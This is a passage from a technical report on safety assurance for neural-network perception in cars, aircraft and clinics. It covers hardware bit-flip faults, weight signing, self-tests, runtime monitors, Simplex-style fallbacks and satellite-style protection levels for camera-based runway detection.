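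When they chose the two weights at random, there were no collisions. To find damaging bits, they then ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path, took the top 100, and repeatedly chose the bit whose flip changed that path most. They also timed the flips for risky moments, such as when the car was close to the one ahead. Of 400 runs, 24.5% ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision.

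These percentages describe something closer to a skilled attack and do not estimate the danger from cosmic rays, which flip bits at random. They show that testing random flips is a poor way to find the worst ones. The random result is also less reassuring than it looks, because those trials flipped only sign bits and a natural fault can also hit an exponent.

Error-correcting memory would stop some of these faults. The usual kind stores extra check bits with each block of data, corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two. Zhao and colleagues used pairs of bit flips because such memory cannot correct them, but that is true only when both bits are in the same block. Their search chooses bits one at a time from 100 weights, so some pairs may have been in different blocks and therefore correctable.

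### Checksums and signatures

The hash that identifies the weights file in the safety case can also show whether the file in the car has changed, unless an attacker can replace both the file and the stored hash. A digital signature solves this problem because only the holder of a private key can create it, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models, which lists a hash for every file and puts one signature over the whole list. A car maker could therefore sign the weights together with the configuration files, and the car could refuse a mismatched set.

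A signature check at start-up cannot detect a bit that flips in working memory ten minutes later. To detect that, the car has to recalculate a checksum from the weights in memory while it drives. Rahaman and colleagues place the check in hardware, between the memory and the circuits that do the multiplication. In their design for a small accelerator, the check detected every single-bit flip and added 0.41% to the circuit's area. It needs no extra memory because they store the check bits in the lowest bits of weights that have little effect on the result.

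Their full method also repairs errors, and it kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits wrong. However, their fault model places errors only in the sensitive layers they protect, while real faults could also hit the layers that hold the check bits. Hiding check bits also alters the weights slightly, so the team should test and sign the altered file.

Even if every weight is intact, the processor can still multiply or add wrongly. A checksum on the arithmetic can reveal this. Suppose a layer has two outputs, calculated from the inputs 5 and 6:

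- 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17
- 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The weights in the two columns add up to 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which matches 17 + 39. If a fault changes 17 to 18, the two totals no longer match. But if another fault also changes 39 to 38, the errors cancel and the check passes.

Tests on real chips have shown that such checks can miss errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) compares two checking methods by injecting errors into the integer arithmetic of an NVIDIA GPU. Both methods detected all the single-bit errors in 20 trials, but one missed every error in ten trials of a particular multi-bit pattern confined to one row. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in over three million simulator hours of fault injection into the logic gates of a production-class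 GPU. A safety case therefore needs more than evidence that a check catches every single-bit error.

### Stored inputs with known answers

A more direct self-test gives the network a stored input and compares its output with the recorded correct output. This tests the memory, processor and software together, which ordinary health checks may not do.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small computer in a proton beam repeatedly classified ten images, in random order and in blocks of 100. In one block, it gave 61 correct answers and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the images showed a bird. The program kept running, each answer arrived on time, the system log showed no error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just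 before the block, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory.

The sequence ended when the program reloaded the model on schedule, and the next block failed to complete, so the researchers could not tell how long the fault would have lasted or whether reloading had cleared it. The experiment does not show how often this would happen in service, because they recorded only two episodes of wrong answers and seven interruptions, and a proton beam is far more intense than natural radiation. But it shows that a computer can pass its usual health checks while its network gives useless answers. Testing the network on a known image with a protected answer would have revealed the fault at the first test after it began.

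The self-test should compare the output numbers as well as the final class. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier neutron experiment in which 2,932 of 5,985 runs of an image classifier gave corrupted numbers without crashing. The class changed in only 46 of these, so a test that checked just the class would have missed more than 98% of the corrupted runs. Many of those errors were harmless for the image being classified, but if the cause is a damaged weight, it may change the answer for another image. If the product's arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the test can require identical output. Otherwise it needs a small tolerance.

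Manufacturers can also build self-tests into the accelerator. The method in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) sends four test inputs through the multiplication circuits each time the accelerator loads a new block of weights. For one common image network, the tests had detected 88.7% of the simulated faults after the first layer. The figure rose quickly over the next two layers because each new set of weights exposes faults that earlier ones had hidden. It hardly changed after the seventh layer.

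### Limits on internal values

Developers can record the range of values that each layer produces during testing, then have the product clip any value outside that range or raise an alarm. This takes little computation and works well against a flipped exponent bit, because a number with 37 digits falls far outside the recorded range. It works less well in an 8-bit network, where the wrong weight of −0.63 lies within the normal range of −0.64 to 0.635 and may produce results that look normal.

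Rahaman and colleagues point out that clipping limits the damage but does not restore the original weight. Clipping can also change an undamaged network's answer if an unusual but valid image produces a value beyond the recorded range. The team should therefore test the network with the limits in place.

### Diagnostic coverage and the test interval

Functional-safety engineers combine such checks and estimate their diagnostic coverage, which is the proportion of a hardware part's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. If faults in a chip could disable the pedestrian detector 1,000 times per billion hours of operation, 99% coverage would leave 10 per billion hours. According to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, the standard's targets for single faults that lead directly to a hazard are 90%, 97% and 99% for its three most demanding safety levels.

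The coverage percentage depends on which faults the engineers considered. A check that finds every single-bit error has 100% coverage if the list contains only those, and less if the list also includes the multi-bit errors that GPUs produce. The engineers must also decide how to count harmless faults. In tests of *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a neural-network accelerator designed for satellites, researchers injected 100,000 faults per scenario and put those with no noticeable effect in a separate category. Counting such faults as successes of the safety mechanism would inflate its coverage.

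A fault must also be detected early enough for the car to react before the fault can lead to a hazard. The time available is called the fault tolerant time interval. It must cover both the diagnostic test interval, which is the time between two runs of a test, and the time the car needs to react. If a failed detector becomes dangerous after 500 milliseconds and switching to the fallback takes 200, the test must run at least every 300 milliseconds. Texas Instruments (2022), in safety documentation for one of its chips, leaves the choice of test interval to the company that builds the chip into a product, because the chip maker does not know how quickly the product becomes dangerous after a fault.

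At 30 frames a second, running a known-answer image every 300 milliseconds would take up one in nine of the network's runs. Checking the weights takes less time. The SMIRK detector's 7.5 million weights would occupy 7.5 megabytes in 8-bit form, and reading them at 5 gigabytes a second would take 1.5 milliseconds. A start-up test alone would be far too slow, because in the OpenPilot experiment, bit flips chosen to steer the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average.

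Periodic tests detect only faults that persist. If a particle strike corrupts the calculation for one camera frame but leaves no lasting damage, the next test will pass. To detect such an error, the chip has to check every calculation or repeat it and compare the results. For the pedestrian detector, a later component that combines several frames may make one bad frame harmless, and the safety case can then justify a less demanding check.

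### An intact model in a changed environment

Intact software does not guarantee functional integrity, and these checks cannot detect changes outside the computer. A stored test image bypasses the camera and goes directly to the processor, so the detector will still recognise it even if a repair shop has aimed the camera too low to capture people far ahead.

The weight estimator could fail in the same way. If an operator fits equipment that changes how much power the helicopter needs at a given weight, the installed network may still match the trained one to within 0.0000007, but both may be wrong by far more than the designers allowed.

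## What can be monitored while the component runs?

Checks on memory and processors can reveal a damaged neural network, but an intact one may still miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. Labels expose such misses in testing, but there are no labels on the road, and the detector is needed because the car has no other reliable way to find every pedestrian. A runtime monitor, which checks a component during operation and can trigger a safe response, therefore has to rely on indirect signs that the detector may be wrong, such as unusual weather or disagreement with a second sensor.

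In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) review research on runtime monitors and classify them mainly by what they observe. They warn that results conflict, and that several methods with good published results did poorly in a later comparison. Still, what a monitor observes determines which errors it cannot detect.

Some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states or future events, or because they take too long to calculate (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*). For example, the grip a wet road will give a car is hard to measure until the car brakes.

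### Operating conditions and input images

The simplest substitute is to check whether the system is within its operational design domain. A car can compare its position, speed and rain-sensor reading with the limits in the safety case, using rules that engineers can verify like conventional software. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It checks, among other things, that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to one side. Their data set had no weather information, so the monitor would accept an image full of fog. Even a monitor that checked every limit would miss all the errors that the network makes in permitted conditions.

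A second monitor in the same experiment checks for out-of-distribution inputs. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. A stricter cut-off catches more unusual images but also rejects more normal ones. If the team excludes the most extreme 1% at each end of all four ranges, the monitor will reject up to 8% of images that are no different from the training images.

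Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, instead base their limits on the network's performance. Their network inspects welds in a Renault factory. They tested it on images with artificially altered brightness and blur to find the levels at which its score dropped sharply, and the monitor raises an alarm beyond those levels.

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that performance on new data cannot be guaranteed without checking that inputs fit the expected distribution. The check is not sufficient, because a network can handle some strange images well and fail on ordinary ones. A check based on brightness and number of edges would also barely distinguish an empty road from the same road with a distant pedestrian.

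An autoencoder like SMIRK's can react to unfamiliar content as well as to bad light. But Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well may still cause the detector to make an error. A gradual change, such as more scooters in traffic, may never make any single image look unusual, so detecting it requires comparing data over weeks.

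### Activations and uncertainty estimates

Other monitors check values inside the network. The third monitor in the runway experiment uses the numbers that the network's last internal layer produces for each detection. The researchers recorded these numbers for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and stored the range of values in each group. A new detection raises an alarm if its numbers fall outside the ranges of every group. Dario and colleagues point out that the cause of such an alarm is unclear, since the image may have been unusual or the network may have misread an ordinary one.

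This method examines only the detections that the network makes, so it cannot detect when the network has missed the runway completely, which is a serious safety gap. Likewise, a monitor that can only reject detections does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes rules about how a network's internal representation of a scene may change over time. These rules can be checked without separately estimating every object's position and speed. However, according to the paper, the similarity of two representations may not reflect the differences that matter for the rule. For example, two scenes could have similar representations even though only one has a child in the road.

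A network's own confidence score is an obvious thing to monitor, and reading it takes almost no effort. In a classifier, the score usually comes from the softmax function, which scales the outputs so that they add up to 1. Ferreira and colleagues caution that this scaling does not make the outputs meaningful probabilities, and that networks are often highly confident when wrong.

One alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image with different parts randomly switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Another, an ensemble, runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Ten runs take about ten times as much computing as one, which may be more than a car's computer can handle. Both methods also fail when all the runs or networks make the same mistake, for example because no training image showed an overturned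 truck.

### Second sensors and physical rules

A monitor can also compare the network's output with independent measurements. A satellite receiver does this by checking its signals against one another. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that compare the output of a camera-based network with lidar points or a second camera's view. A disagreement can reveal an object the network missed, which a monitor could not find by examining the network's detections alone.

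Such comparisons work best for geometry. A lidar can confirm that something solid stands 20 metres ahead, but it cannot distinguish a 50 speed-limit sign from an 80 one. Physical rules have the same limit. SMIRK's rule that pedestrians stay on the ground excludes a floating figure but accepts a roadside poster of a person.

Kaakai and Raffi list as a design principle that a monitor must not share dangerous failure modes with the component it checks. A monitor would violate this principle if its camera were behind the same dirty windscreen as the component's camera, or if it took the car's position from the network it is supposed to check.

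### Plausibility over time

Real objects move continuously, so if a pedestrian appears, disappears and reappears in successive frames, or jumps three metres in a thirtieth of a second, at least one detection is probably wrong. Kaakai and Raffi propose monitoring three periods at once. A check on the present detects a value outside its limits, a check on the near past detects oscillation, and a check on the near future projects the trend to detect a value about to leave its limits. When they published, they had built only the check on the present.

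They include time because a well-designed system has no single point of failure, so one wrong output should not cause an accident by itself. A persistent error is more dangerous because another part may fail while it lasts. But a persistent error can also look plausible. If the detector misses a parked trailer in every frame, a monitor can't catch the error by looking for flicker.

### Uncertainty wrappers

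Instead of only raising an alarm, an uncertainty wrapper estimates how likely the network is to be wrong under the present conditions. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). The wrapper treats the network as a sealed box, so a separate team can build it without retraining anything. For the pedestrian detector, the team would proceed as follows:

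1. It chooses quality factors that the car can measure, such as rain, darkness, motion blur and dirt on the lens.
2. It runs the detector on labelled images and records the factors and the errors. A program then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is it dark?", that sorts the images into groups with similar error rates.
3. It sorts fresh labelled images with the same tree and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in each group, at a chosen level of confidence.
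4. In the car, the wrapper measures the factors, follows the tree to the matching group and reports that group's bound.

Suppose the detector misses 5 of 5,000 pedestrians in the clear-daylight group and 60 of 1,000 in the night-rain group. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bounds on the miss rate are about 0.3% and 9%. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) defines a dependable estimate as such a justified upper bound at a stated confidence. The paper also uses pedestrian detection to illustrate the method.

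The wrapper separately estimates the probability that the car is outside its design domain, for example from GPS. If it conservatively counts every answer outside the domain as wrong, a 1% chance of being outside raises the daylight bound from 0.3% to about 1.3%.

Bounds that depend on the situation allow higher availability than a single worst-case figure. A car that had to assume a 9% miss rate at all times would have to drive slowly even on a clear day. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* gives this as a reason for using such bounds. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a related method that takes the relevant conditions from the hazard analysis and combines them with the model's uncertainty in a network of conditional probabilities. Its example is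 object detection in a self-parking car.

Small groups limit how low a wrapper's error bounds can be. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the method to classifying blood cells, at 99% confidence. Each group had to contain at least 200 examples for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, but only 50 for the other types. Even with no errors, the bound can be no lower than 2.3% for a group of 200 examples and 8.8% for a group of 50.

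The bound also describes the average for a group of images, not each image in it. In clear daylight, the woman in the dark coat gets the same 0.3% as everyone else, because no quality factor measures the contrast between her coat and the van behind her.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the wrapper to a series of images. The network tested misclassified 7.9% of images of German traffic signs. A majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 3.7% by the tenth image. Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images gave far too optimistic estimates, because dirt on a sign affects every image of it.

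The extended wrapper adds factors to the decision tree, such as the share of earlier answers that agree with the current vote, and learns from data how much they matter. This avoids multiplying. In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could give an error bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

That confidence is calculated as if the calibration images were independent, but they came from only 392 recorded approaches to signs, each reused 28 times with different simulated weather. In the extreme case where each approach counts as one trial, even 392 trials without an error would support a bound no lower than 1.7%.

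### What a monitor adds to the safety argument

A monitor can lower the performance required of the network itself. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* with invented figures for a network that recognises stop signs. The network is allowed to miss at most 2 signs in 1,000 without warning the rest of the car. They assume that 0.5 in 1,000 uses fall outside the design domain and that the network fails in all of these.

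| What the argument includes | Highest miss rate that tests may show |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| A monitor that detects at least 30% of misses | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| A GPS check as well, which detects about half of the uses outside the domain | 2.5 in 1,000 |

Kläs and colleagues recommend using general out-of-distribution detectors but give them no numerical credit. A team has enough ordinary images to measure a detector's false-alarm rate, but it cannot measure the detection rate in the same way because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the design domain. The GPS check is different because the team can estimate how often cars cross the border and how often GPS would detect the crossing.

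### The Simplex architecture

Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies cover how to raise an alarm but include little about what the system should do next. The usual starting point for designing that response is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems. It has a complex component that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple verified component, and a switch that transfers control to the simple one when safety requires it.

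In the original form of Simplex, the monitor checks before each action whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If it could, the monitor accepts the action without checking whether the complex component is right. The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep it safe, so a monitor that waits for visible danger may act too late.

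This works if the monitor has correct information about the state of the world. If a network supplies that information and misses a pedestrian, the monitor's calculation omits the pedestrian too. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which gives the safety layer its own lidar and a conventional program for finding obstacles. The program does not classify obstacles, but within its stated limits it detects every one whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If the driving network does not respond to such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop.

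Shielding is a milder form of intervention that blocks or changes individual unsafe actions but leaves the complex controller in charge. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled data to put confidence intervals around the rates at which a perception component makes each kind of error. The shield uses these intervals and the observations so far to work out which situations the system could be in, and blocks actions that might be too risky. Its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and requires the true error rates to lie within the intervals, so unexpected fog could invalidate it by changing those rates.

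*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) has the secondary aim of changing the original system's behaviour as little as possible, because a shield that always stopped the car would prevent many accidents but would be useless.

### The time from error to harm

The time a monitor has depends on speed, distance and brakes. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.3 metres, so the safety layer is sure to detect a child 0.9 metres tall from 30 metres away. The child is standing still in the lane of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the detector misses the child. As in the test-track example, the car needs 12.3 metres of full braking to stop on a dry road. It covers the other 17.7 metres in 1.27 seconds, so everything from detection to full braking has to happen within that time.

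The table compares two lidars. The program waits until three successive scans show the obstacle, so that it doesn't brake for a stray reflection. All the times are illustrative assumptions, although Bansal and colleagues also used two scans a second in their driving simulation.

| Step | 10 scans a second | 2 scans a second |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first scan, at worst | 0.10 s | 0.50 s |
| Two more scans to confirm | 0.20 s | 1.00 s |
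| Calculation and switch | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Time before full braking | 0.55 s | 1.75 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 7.6 m | 24.3 m |
| Distance covered including braking | 19.9 m | 36.6 m |

With the faster lidar, the car stops about 10 metres short of the child. With the slower one, it hits the child at about 37 km/h, even though the monitor detected the error and the brakes worked. The highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 43 km/h with the slower lidar and 64 km/h with the faster one.

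For a person lying in the road, 0.4 metres high, the same formula guarantees detection only within 5 metres. Even with the faster lidar, the car would have to drive at 20 km/h or less to protect that person. Guaranteeing detection of low obstacles can therefore require a lower speed than the car's owner will accept.

Confirming an alarm over several scans reduces false alarms but uses up the time available. With the slower lidar in this example, acting on the first scan would save a full second, enough for the car to stop about 7 metres short of the child.

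### Fallbacks in a car, an aircraft and a clinic

Ferreira and colleagues warn that the common fallbacks for cars can be dangerous. Emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Handing control to the driver is hazardous when the driver must react quickly. If the driver in the example needed three seconds to look up and brake, the car would travel 42 metres first. Kläs and colleagues also list reducing speed, switching to a less capable but proven algorithm, and a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping.

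Sometimes the system can keep working with a less precise answer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a network that cannot distinguish a car from a truck could report a vehicle instead. That is enough for keeping a safe distance, though perhaps not for predicting how the vehicle will turn. A backup sensor helps if the main sensor has failed, but may not help if the object is unfamiliar.

An aircraft on approach can't brake to a stop as it could on the ground, but if a monitor rejects the runway detector's output, the pilots can use other instruments or abort the landing. At 70 metres a second, an alarm 3 nautical miles from the runway leaves them about 79 seconds, while one at 0.08 nautical miles leaves about two. A safety case that relies on the pilots has to show either that they can respond in those two seconds or that the system no longer needs the network by then. A small drone has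 an easier option because it can often hover.

In a clinic, the fallback is usually a person. A laboratory can set aside a doubtful blood sample for a technician to examine under a microscope, and a few minutes' delay seldom matters. But technicians' time is scarce. If the laboratory analyses 2,000 samples a day and the monitor rejects 5% of them, technicians have to examine 100 a day by hand. For an urgent case, waiting for a technician may be more dangerous than accepting a small chance of error.

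### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can stop the car for an obstacle that poses no threat, such as a van parked beside the road, because its safety layer has no lane information. The driving network detects lanes, but according to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards such as ISO 26262 forbid a safety layer from using such unverifiable outputs. The usual reason for this rule is that an error in the network could otherwise disable the mechanism meant to contain it.

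Synergistic Simplex allows an exception. Its safety layer uses the network's lane boundaries to decide how to respond to each obstacle the lidar finds. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores those further away.

The proof represents the driving software as a diagram in which arrows show how an error in one function can spread to another. It divides the network's functions into three groups by their relation to the obstacle detector, which is the function that the safety layer protects:

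- **Independent functions.** No chain of arrows connects them to the obstacle detector in either direction. The safety layer may use them, and lane detection belongs here.
- **Upstream functions.** They feed the obstacle detector. The safety layer may not use them, because one error could then defeat both the detector and its protection.
- **Downstream functions.** They depend on the obstacle detector. Using them would create a loop that the proof does not cover, so the design excludes them.

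Under these rules, an error in obstacle detection alone still cannot cause a collision. An error in both obstacle and lane detection can. Suppose that a lane error leads to an accident 20% of the time by itself, that a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and that a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The formulas in the proof then give these accident probabilities:

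| What fails | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane detection | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 92% | 20% | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk in the last row as marginal. They also place it outside the guarantee, because Perception Simplex does not guarantee safety when lane detection fails. The risk is outside the guarantee, but the proof does not show that it is small. Its importance depends on how often the two functions fail together.

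Two functions that the proof treats as independent may well fail together. Its definition of independence only rules out one function feeding the other, so both may still depend on the same source. In the driving experiment, a single network, TransFuser++, detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or a damaged shared layer could spoil both outputs at once. A safety case would need test evidence on joint failures as well as a diagram showing that neither function feeds the other.

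The proof also assumes that the sensors work, that the safety layer's own checks are correct and that the car starts in a state from which it can always brake safely. It assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path.

To test the design, the researchers simulated the network missing a parked obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs when controlled by the network alone, but always stopped in time with either Simplex design. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it completed the route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex.

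A second link, in the opposite direction, lets the safety layer send the planning software the location of the missed obstacle and request a new route. The safety layer checks the new route before accepting it and can still brake if the check fails, so the link does not weaken the guarantee. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and the lane-link tests used clear daylight and no other traffic. They also assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they measured how much unnecessary braking the design avoids but not how often a wrong lane boundary would make the safety layer ignore a real obstacle.

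## How can trust in a single output be expressed as a number?

The monitors described so far raise an alarm or give an error rate for a group of similar images. But a pilot landing with the help of a camera needs to know how far the displayed position could be from the true one at that moment. Satellite receivers in aircraft have calculated such a figure, in metres, for decades. Researchers have recently adapted the calculation to a neural network that detects the runway.

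### Alert limit, protection level and integrity risk

The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate, and engineers set it in advance. The protection level is an error bound that the receiver recalculates throughout the flight. The true error should exceed this bound only with a small, stated probability. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the pilot gets no warning within an allowed time, called the time to alert. According to Navipedia, integrity risk has no standard definition, and some versions leave out the time to alert.

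The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* gives the values for LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach that can bring an aircraft down to about 200 feet before the pilot has to see the runway. The alert limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, the time to alert is 6 seconds, and the integrity risk must stay below 2 in 10 million per approach. A separate accuracy requirement is that 95% of vertical errors stay below 4 metres.

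The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the vertical protection level is 20 metres, the pilot can continue the approach. If it rises to 50 metres, the pilot has to stop relying on the system, even though the actual error may be only 2 metres. The dangerous case is a protection level of 20 metres and a true error of 40 metres, because the pilot continues with an intolerable error and no warning.

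A protection level has to be both trustworthy and small. A receiver that always gave a protection level of 10 kilometres would never mislead anyone, but pilots could not use it to land. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) reports that mobile-phone standards have adopted a similar framework for positioning.

### How redundant measurements reveal a fault

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) lets a receiver check its measurements against one another. A receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. Any further satellites provide spare measurements, and all the measurements should be consistent with one position.

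*Advanced RAIM* illustrates the test with two measurements of a position on a line. Suppose each normally has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the readings are 0 and 10 metres. The best estimate is their average, 5 metres. But the difference between two readings normally has a standard deviation of 1.41 metres, so these are 7.1 standard deviations apart. At least one is almost certainly faulty. The receiver cannot identify which, but it can raise an alarm.

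With more measurements, the receiver finds the position that fits them best and calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the values expected at that position. It divides each residual by the measurement's normal standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A large total indicates a fault. *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014) derives this test and compares it with solution separation, which recalculates the position without the suspect satellites and checks how far the position moves.

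### From satellites to runway corners

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, apply the residual test to a camera. Their measurements are the positions of the runway's four corners in the image. The corners' positions on the ground are already known. For each image, the system works as follows:

1. A neural network marks the four corners and gives a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate.
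2. A least-squares fit finds the aircraft's pose, meaning the position and orientation from which the real runway would best match the marks. Coordinates with large standard deviations count for less.
3. The program calculates where the corners should appear from that pose.
4. It compares these points with the network's marks, weights the residuals by the standard deviations, and rejects the whole set if the sum of squares is too large.

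In an illustrative case, four points give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. This leaves two degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways the points can be inconsistent with one another. If the errors are normally distributed and the standard deviations are right, the sum of squared normalized residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and its probability of exceeding a value x is e^(−x/2). Setting this equal to a false-alarm probability of 0.001 gives a threshold of x = −2 ln 0.001 ≈ 13.8.

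A sum of 3 would pass, since noise alone produces a sum at least that large in 22% of images. A sum of 40 would fail, because noise alone would produce a sum at least that large in about two in a billion images.

Even a false-alarm probability of 0.001 is too high for a landing, because at 30 images a second it would cause a false alarm about every 33 seconds on average. Reducing the probability to 1 in 100,000 raises the threshold to 23.0, which also lets larger faults pass.

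The paper's pseudocode contains a mistake, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text instead. The pseudocode rejects the marks when the chi-squared density is high, but with two degrees of freedom the density is highest when the marks fit well.

### What the landing system achieved

Valentin and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They cropped each image to a square of 224 by 224 pixels that contained the whole runway, so they assumed that an earlier step had already found the right runway.

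The average error was between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels, depending on the network. Versions with a conventional final layer had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. These are pixels of the reduced image, and close to the runway each may cover several pixels of the original. All the networks processed at least 30 images a second on a laptop.

For the remaining tests, the team used the network with an error of 0.80 pixels. They checked its calibration, for example whether about 90% of errors fell inside the ranges that should contain 90% of them. The network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers estimate that increasing every standard deviation by about 20% would correct this overconfidence on the validation images.

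If the true standard deviations are only 1.2 times the stated ones, the sum of squares is 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the false-alarm probability in the illustrative example rises from 0.001 to about 0.008. If the network overstates its standard deviations instead, false alarms become rarer, but larger faults pass the test.

To test fault detection, the researchers started from a mistake in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose of the aircraft fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the residuals were large. The researchers then simulated the same mistake in all the validation images. On their graph, the faulty cases are clearly separate from the normal ones. The researchers give no detection rate and tested no smaller faults, so the experiment shows that the method can detect a large error of this type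 but not how small an error it can detect.

### Computing a protection level

A set of corners can pass the test and still contain a fault. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how far such a fault could move the estimated pose. For each coordinate of the pose,

protection level = (worst slope × largest undetected fault) + noise margin.

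The slope is the error that a fault causes in the estimate, divided by the residual it produces. A fault with a steep slope is dangerous because it causes a large error but only a small residual.

The two readings on a line illustrate the formula. As in the paper, suppose each measurement is faulty once in 10,000 uses and the permitted integrity risk is 10 in a million, half for noise and half for faults.

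1. If one reading is wrong by 10 metres, the average moves by 5 metres and the readings end up 7.1 standard deviations apart. The slope is 5 ÷ 7.1, or about 0.71 metres per standard deviation.
2. One of the two readings is faulty in about 200 uses per million. The budget allows 5 undetected faults per million, so the test may miss 1 fault in 40. With a false-alarm probability of 0.001, the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations, and the test misses a fault of 5.25 standard deviations 1 time in 40.
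3. Multiplying the slope by this fault gives 3.7 metres.
4. The average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. Normal errors exceed 4.56 standard deviations 5 times in a million, so the noise margin is 3.2 metres.

The protection level is therefore 6.9 metres. The system is available with an alert limit of 10 metres but not with a limit of 5 metres, even if the two readings agree perfectly.

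A runway corner can be wrong in any direction in the image, so the method looks for the direction with the steepest slope for each corner and keeps the worst result. At least three correct points must remain, because six unknowns require six coordinates. With four corners, the method can therefore allow for only one faulty corner at a time, and allowing for two requires at least five points.

The researchers tried this on a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long. They added random noise with a standard deviation of one pixel to the calculated positions of the points, without using images or a neural network.

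| Points | Aircraft's orientation | Distance to runway | Protection level along the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Estimated from the image | 2 km | Over 700 m |
| 4 | Supplied by another instrument | 2 km | Under 140 m |
| 4 | Estimated from the image | 1 km | Over 400 m |
| 30 | Estimated from the image | 1 km | Under 26 m |

Distance along the runway is hard to judge from straight ahead. At 2 kilometres, moving this camera 10 metres closer widens the near end of the runway by less than one pixel. The bounds across the runway and in height were 24 to 52 metres when the system estimated orientation from the image, but fell to about 2.5 and 6 metres at 2 kilometres when another instrument supplied the orientation.

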